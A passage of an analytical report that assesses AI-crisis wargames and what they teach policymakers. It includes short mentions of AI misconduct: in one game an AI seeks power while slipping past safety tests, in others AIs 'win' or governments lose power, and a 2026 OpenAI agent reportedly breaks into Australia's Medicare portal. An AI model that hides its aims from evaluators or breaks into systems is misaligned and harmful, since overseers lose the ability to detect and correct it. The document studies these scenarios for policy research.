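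Epstein also had models rule on the same actions twice. The models changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes the second time when they started from the rulebook's target, and 14% to 16% when they set the target themselves. Getting identical rulings, one of the main attractions of using models, therefore requires fixed rules.

An overall success rate can stay nearly the same even when many individual outcomes change. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. One of the exercise's published findings, that new AI agents resumed their predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel.

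Epstein belongs to the organisation that created the exercise, and had no human adjudicators for comparison. The models might be more or less consistent than the facilitators of Intelligence Rising. In the meantime, if facilitators log their rulings, organisers could check them by having several models rule on the same actions after the game, then report which conclusions depend on a few disputed rulings. Consistency matters less in teaching, where speed is useful. A few seminars at the US Army War College have used language models to adjudicate faster, according to War Room (2026).

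### Models as coders

Solopova and colleagues also used GPT-4o to code the explanations for each choice, sorting them into categories such as deterrence or humanitarian protection, and people who knew the simulations reviewed a subset. A model could code all 200 hours of a series like Intelligence Rising if transcripts existed, while a human analyst would probably have to sample. Organisers can also hide the hypothesis and the countries' names from the model, as they would when blinding human coders.

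But the organisers write the categories, and a model may apply a bad category to every page. To check its work, two people could code a random sample without seeing the model's labels. If they reach a Cohen's kappa of 0.7 with each other but the model reaches only 0.4 with either of them, the organisers should not rely on the model's counts, however many pages it has coded.

### Testing a scenario before people play it

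The best reply to Cohen is that a model can be useful without behaving like an official. Designers can use it to test how sensitive an exercise is to its wording and rules before they run it with people.

The designers of Robot Insurgency could have a model play the first turn 200 times with an unknown attacker and 200 times with a known one. If requests for better attribution disappeared when the attacker was known but requests for backup communications continued, the designers would have good reason to treat attribution as a premise. The designers of Intelligence Rising could give governments four policy actions per turn instead of two. If government policy stopped being mostly reactive, the two-action limit probably produced much of that pattern.

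A warning from such a test is more useful than an all-clear, because designers can investigate it by rereading the briefing or working through the rules. An all-clear is less reliable because people may react to a detail that the model ignored. Some warnings will be false, as when GPT-3.5 responded to the crew's training and the experts did not. Testing several models would help catch the quirks of any one of them.

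The evidence best supports using language models where people can check the output: testing drafts, choosing which comparison to run with human groups, re-examining logged rulings, and coding transcripts alongside people. According to an article in Defense One (2025), AI is relatively sound in wargames on familiar topics, where designers can cross-check the results, and riskier on unfamiliar ones. An AGI crisis is extremely unfamiliar, so simulated players are weak evidence of what officials would do in one. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of models and officials in the same AI crisis exercise. RAND could attempt this comparison with scenarios it has already written, if players recorded their decisions on a standard form.

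## Have the lessons matched other exercises and later events?

Researchers can't yet compare an AGI exercise with a real AGI crisis, but they have compared role-play with the outcomes of smaller conflicts. By late 2026, they could also compare the published lessons with other AI exercises and a few real events.

### How well does role-play predict real conflicts?

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) tested three ways of predicting the decisions made in eight real disputes. Some students read a description of a dispute with the names disguised and picked the most likely decision from a short list. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, did the same. In the third method, *simulated interaction*, students acted out the dispute as the opposing sides. The table gives the share of correct forecasts.

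| Dispute | Guessing | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telecoms takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in new plant | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
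| Iraq and Syria over river water, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about one time in 256. The role-players' most common answer was right in seven of the eight. When 77 academics, students and professionals guessed beforehand how the methods would do, their median guess was higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-players (40%).

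The accuracy of role-playing seems to come more from participants interacting than from imagining the roles. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 second-year students to predict decisions in nine conflicts by thinking about the parties' roles, without acting them out. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the others 33%, hardly better than the 28% expected from guessing. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time.

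That difference matters for RAND's US exercises, where every player is an American official. Those players predict China's response in roughly the way the naval students made their predictions. In Intelligence Rising, a team plays China and responds to the other teams, so its players should anticipate a rival's moves better, provided someone in the room can portray the rival.

Some critics of an earlier study by Green, which included five of these disputes, suggested that game theory suits some kinds of conflict better than others. Green then added the takeover, the grievance and the water dispute, which resemble conflicts that game theorists had already tried to predict. The game theorists were right 39% of the time on the new disputes, up from 26% on the old ones, but the role-players were still right more often, at 63%.

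The blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) reports another objection, from a critic named Bolton, who argued that designers need game theory to set up a role-play. If so, part of the credit for a good forecast belongs to the designer. Green also compiled the list of possible decisions after the dispute was over in six of the eight cases. This hindsight may make the 62% higher than role-players would achieve on a dispute that is still open. Hindsight can't easily explain the gap between the methods, because all the forecasters chose from the same lists.

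The right answer was sometimes debatable too. Green asked five people to rate how well each option described what had really happened. For the grievance, the nurses and the water dispute, most thought no option matched completely. Without those three disputes, the role-players' average falls to 53% and the game theorists' to 16%, which is below the 27% expected from guessing.

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, defended the earlier study against the journal's reviewers. Role-play cut the errors of unaided judgement by about as much in the three easiest cases (48%) as in the three hardest (50%), which counts against the worry that Green had picked disputes that were unusually hard to judge. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, also concluded that the critics' concerns did not undermine the case for preferring role-play.

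Armstrong was hardly neutral. With the editor's permission, Armstrong had told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers, and the two later published together. Armstrong called for someone who favoured game theory to repeat the study, but three years later Green still knew of no comparable research by anyone else. Researcher allegiance, which is linked to better results in psychotherapy trials, could therefore have affected these results too.

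Avin and colleagues cite related work by Green and Armstrong as evidence that role-play works. That work gives Intelligence Rising some support, but Green's players had a much easier task. They faced one decision, with three to six possible answers, in a dispute whose parties and aims were already clear. Players of Intelligence Rising invent their own actions over a decade or more of imagined technological change. Of the eight disputes, the one over water is closest to a crisis between great powers, but a single case is weak evidence.

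Role-play can also be useful when its most likely outcome is wrong. Armstrong describes a negotiation over a journal's royalties in which unaided judges put the chance of a cancelled contract at 12%. Role-players cancelled it 42% of the time, and the real contract was cancelled. A publisher who had seen the role-play result would have had good reason to prepare for a cancellation. That kind of preparation is closer to what RAND says its exercises are for.

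### Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

The European exercises used a fictional AI model called FlowGPT, which the players' government had funded and publicly backed. Criminals were using it for cyberattacks on a large scale. In the first turn, the government had some leverage over the developer. It lost that leverage in the second turn, when a rival model appeared that was just as capable, had few safeguards, and was *open-weight*, meaning anyone could download and run it.

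Shamir and colleagues report that players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a more routine problem, when they could have been responding. Acting against the developer was awkward because it meant admitting a policy failure and harming a company the state had treated as a strategic asset. The players also had to choose between sharing intelligence with a few trusted allies and sharing it widely, even with potential adversaries. They thought international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. They preferred giving specific advice to the organisations most at risk over warning the public broadly or staying silent.

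Some of these difficulties were written into the scenario, especially the national champion. The debate about thresholds is more interesting because it arose from a slower emergency. RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario would probably not have produced it, since 26 people were dead in Los Angeles and nobody had to ask whether there was a crisis.

### The AI Futures Project's games

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI, has run its exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. Players have included researchers from AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. A game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. More than a dozen games, with hundreds of participants in all, informed *AI 2027*, the project's scenario of how AI might overtake humans within a few years.

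The game begins in April 2027 of that scenario, when a US company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. Every game has had cyberattacks. In some, China invades Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war. Governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and lose power to the leading company.

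One player has described two games with altered premises. In the first, which resembled a scenario called "Plan A", US leaders were more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect real ones to be, and they led an international agreement to pause AI development. China could not win support for its counterproposal even from economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. The humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", China's leaders had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. The player thought China had too little leverage because the United States had more computing power and more influence over other countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, thought China could have played more aggressively.

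The two games resemble an experiment with only one group in each arm. They differed in which country had cautious leaders, but also in the players' choices and perhaps in the AI's goals, which the person playing the AI drew from a range of safe and dangerous ones. The "Optimal China" game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. That game raises a good question about how a cautious country could restrain a more powerful one, but it can't show that the attempt would fail.

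The player's most useful observation may be that the US companies' safety tests in the "Optimal China" game mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour. They missed an AI that wanted power but would not do anything flagrant to get it.

### Do the organisers agree?

Some lessons recur across all or most of the four groups of exercises:

| Lesson | Intelligence Rising | RAND's US exercises | European exercises | AI Futures |
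|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments depend on information from developers | Yes | Yes, in Two Moonshots | Yes | Not stated, but companies' own tests failed in one game |
| Computer systems need stronger defences before a crisis | Yes | Yes, in Robot Insurgency | Yes | Cyberattacks in every game |
| Rival states need to cooperate | Yes | Players disagreed | Yes, though mainly about allies | A pause agreement worked in one game |
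| Governments need better warning of new diseases | Not a main lesson | Top priority in Viral Uplift | No | No |

The last row shows that a lesson can closely reflect its scenario. Shenk and colleagues report that players ranked biological surveillance as the most important capability, but of these scenarios, only theirs included an AI-generated pandemic.

Governments' dependence on developers for information is a better test, because it comes up in very different situations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2025) observe that AI research has become much more secretive, and recommend that governments require transparency and form their own technically informed views. Predd and colleagues report that players in Two Moonshots had to judge whether a company had really reached AGI. In the European exercises, officials had only the developer's voluntary and possibly biased account of the risks.

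However, the design of each exercise encouraged this lesson. Intelligence Rising lets companies do research in secret. Two Moonshots has a company announce a breakthrough while asking for government support, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. The European officials had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT for themselves. The exercises therefore agree largely because their designers all assumed that companies would know more than governments. That assumption is probably right, since the same is true of drug companies and banks, but we could have concluded this without running the exercises.

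The players contributed more when they discussed how to respond. European officials saw public funding and procurement as ways to make a developer share more. In the "Optimal China" game, the companies' test results would have misled even a government with full access to them, which suggests that sharing may not be enough.

Players in different exercises also treated AI companies differently. In Two Moonshots, they often favoured helping US companies with investment, laxer energy regulations or access to classified data. The Europeans sought leverage over their developer. This could reflect a difference between the United States and Europe, but the Two Moonshots players faced a Chinese AGI programme and the Europeans faced a crime wave, so the scenarios may explain it just as well.

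The four groups of exercises are not independent sources either. The European team used RAND's method, and funders concerned about AI risk supported both RAND's work and Intelligence Rising. The AI Futures Project thanks several people with apparent links to the other exercises for reviewing *AI 2027*. Matt Chessen is presumably the co-author of two RAND reports, and Ramana Kumar is presumably the donor to Intelligence Rising. Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, a partner in the European exercises, and chairs the International AI Safety Report, which those exercises drew on. People who read each other's work tend to worry about the same things and write scenarios about them, though commenting on a draft is a weak connection and none of this suggests copying.

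If the results of the four groups have a correlation of 0.5, an illustrative figure, the formula for effective sample size implies that they provide only as much information as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6, independent results.

*AI 2027* should not count as separate support for the AI Futures games. Earlier games informed the scenario, and games now begin partway through it, so the two are bound to resemble each other.

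### How Intelligence Rising scored itself

Comparing the lessons with later events tests them without relying on other organisers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared their game with real developments up to 2024 and found mixed results.

The game matched later events most clearly in the pace of technology. The designers had sped up AI progress to make an impression on players and to keep world politics familiar throughout the game. To their "chagrin", the timeline they designed in 2019 and 2020 proved more accurate than their own median estimates.

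This was partly luck. The designers were not trying to persuade anyone that the timeline was accurate. Many experts and professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress in those years, so almost any game with a faster timeline would have been more accurate than their forecasts. The paper doesn't list the medians or the dates when the game's technologies actually appeared, so readers cannot calculate how much closer the fast version was.

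The clearest development the game missed was the rise of start-ups. Its company teams represent large firms such as Alphabet, and start-ups appear only as occasional outside shocks. By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledged that small start-ups were leading the development of the most innovative AI. They also had not anticipated ChatGPT specifically, although the game included a surge in the popularity of AI products.

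All of these are things the designers put into the game, so they show how well a few researchers in 2020 understood the AI industry. They do not test whether players' behaviour predicts leaders' behaviour. The paper makes one comparison between players' behaviour and the real world. Players usually worried about privacy, disinformation and bias in the early turns and about catastrophe later, which the paper argues mirrors the wider public debate. But the game introduces more dangerous technology as it goes on, which could explain the shift by itself.

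### Two lessons and the events of 2026

In June 2026, a US executive order proposed a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

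This episode only partly fits the lesson that government policy is reactive and slow. "Reactive" fits reasonably well, because the department acted against models that were already available and improvised with a power over exports. "Slow" fits badly, since the government took a company's best products off the market and the whole episode was over in 19 days. A defender of the lesson could point instead to Congress. By December 4, its members had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI and none had become law, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Whether the lesson held that year therefore depends on which branch of government is considered.

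The June intervention is a better test of the AI Futures Project's reasons for starting its games in April 2027. The project chose that date partly because it thought major government intervention was unlikely before someone built an automated research engineer. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), three months after the Commerce Department acted, OpenAI reported reaching only the goal of an "automated research intern". The premise looks wrong if forcing a company to withdraw its two best models is a major intervention. The project could reply that 19 days is too short to be major, or that the intervention was unlikely but happened anyway.

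The second lesson is that developers need to keep governments informed. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

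The match is closer here, because in both the exercise and the real case, officials knew less than the developer about what its system was doing. The lesson can't be hindsight, since Shamir and colleagues published their call for structured information flows from developers to governments on July 1, more than two months before Australia heard about the breach.

Still, the breach does not show that a duty to report would have solved the problem. Such a duty would have helped if OpenAI knew in June and waited, but if it discovered the breach much later, better monitoring at OpenAI or on the portal was more urgent. The European players had also asked for reviews of how exposed government systems were to attack, and the breach supports that lesson equally well. Both incidents involved former start-ups, a kind of company that had only a minor role in Intelligence Rising's story.

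### Why vague lessons nearly always match

If an exercise produces many lessons, some will match events by luck. Suppose organisers publish 20 lessons and a reader compares each of them with ten prominent events, making 200 pairs. If each pair has a 2% chance of looking like a match by coincidence, the reader should expect four matches and has a 98% chance of finding at least one.

Vague wording makes a chance match more likely. "Slow" is not quantified, and a lesson without a deadline can always come true later. The warning that states will constantly be catching up also exempts states that regulate the pace of progress or invest in foresight, so a government that keeps up can be counted as an exception rather than as evidence against the warning.

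A match is informative only if it would have been unlikely had the lesson been wrong. In symbols,

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if the lesson is right) / P(match if it is wrong).

Suppose a reader thinks a lesson is 50% likely to be right. A vague lesson might match other exercises or later events 95% of the time if it is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong, so a match would raise the reader's confidence to only 54%. For a precise lesson, those figures might be 70% and 10%, and a match would raise the reader's confidence to about 88%.

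"Policy is reactive and slow" could be restated as a forecast: *By December 31, 2027, the United States will not have enacted a federal law that requires developers to let the government test their most capable AI models before release.* Anyone can check this forecast after that date, and Congress could prove it wrong. The word "enacted" matters because most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a current proposal, would take 18 months to start, so a forecast about laws "in force" could come true even if Congress acted in January.

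The forecast also needs a probability, which the facilitators could take from the games. If the US team in Intelligence Rising had required such testing in the first two-year turn of 6 of the 17 documented games (the 6 is invented), they could start from a 65% chance that no such law will pass. They could then grade the forecast with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome set to 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 65% forecast would score 0.12 if it came true and 0.42 if it didn't, while a 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way.

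Organisers could publish 20 forecasts before the next series begins, since one would prove little. They should also collect forecasts on the same questions from people who know the subject but have never played. If those people score just as well, the games have not improved anyone's predictions, even if most of the forecasts come true.
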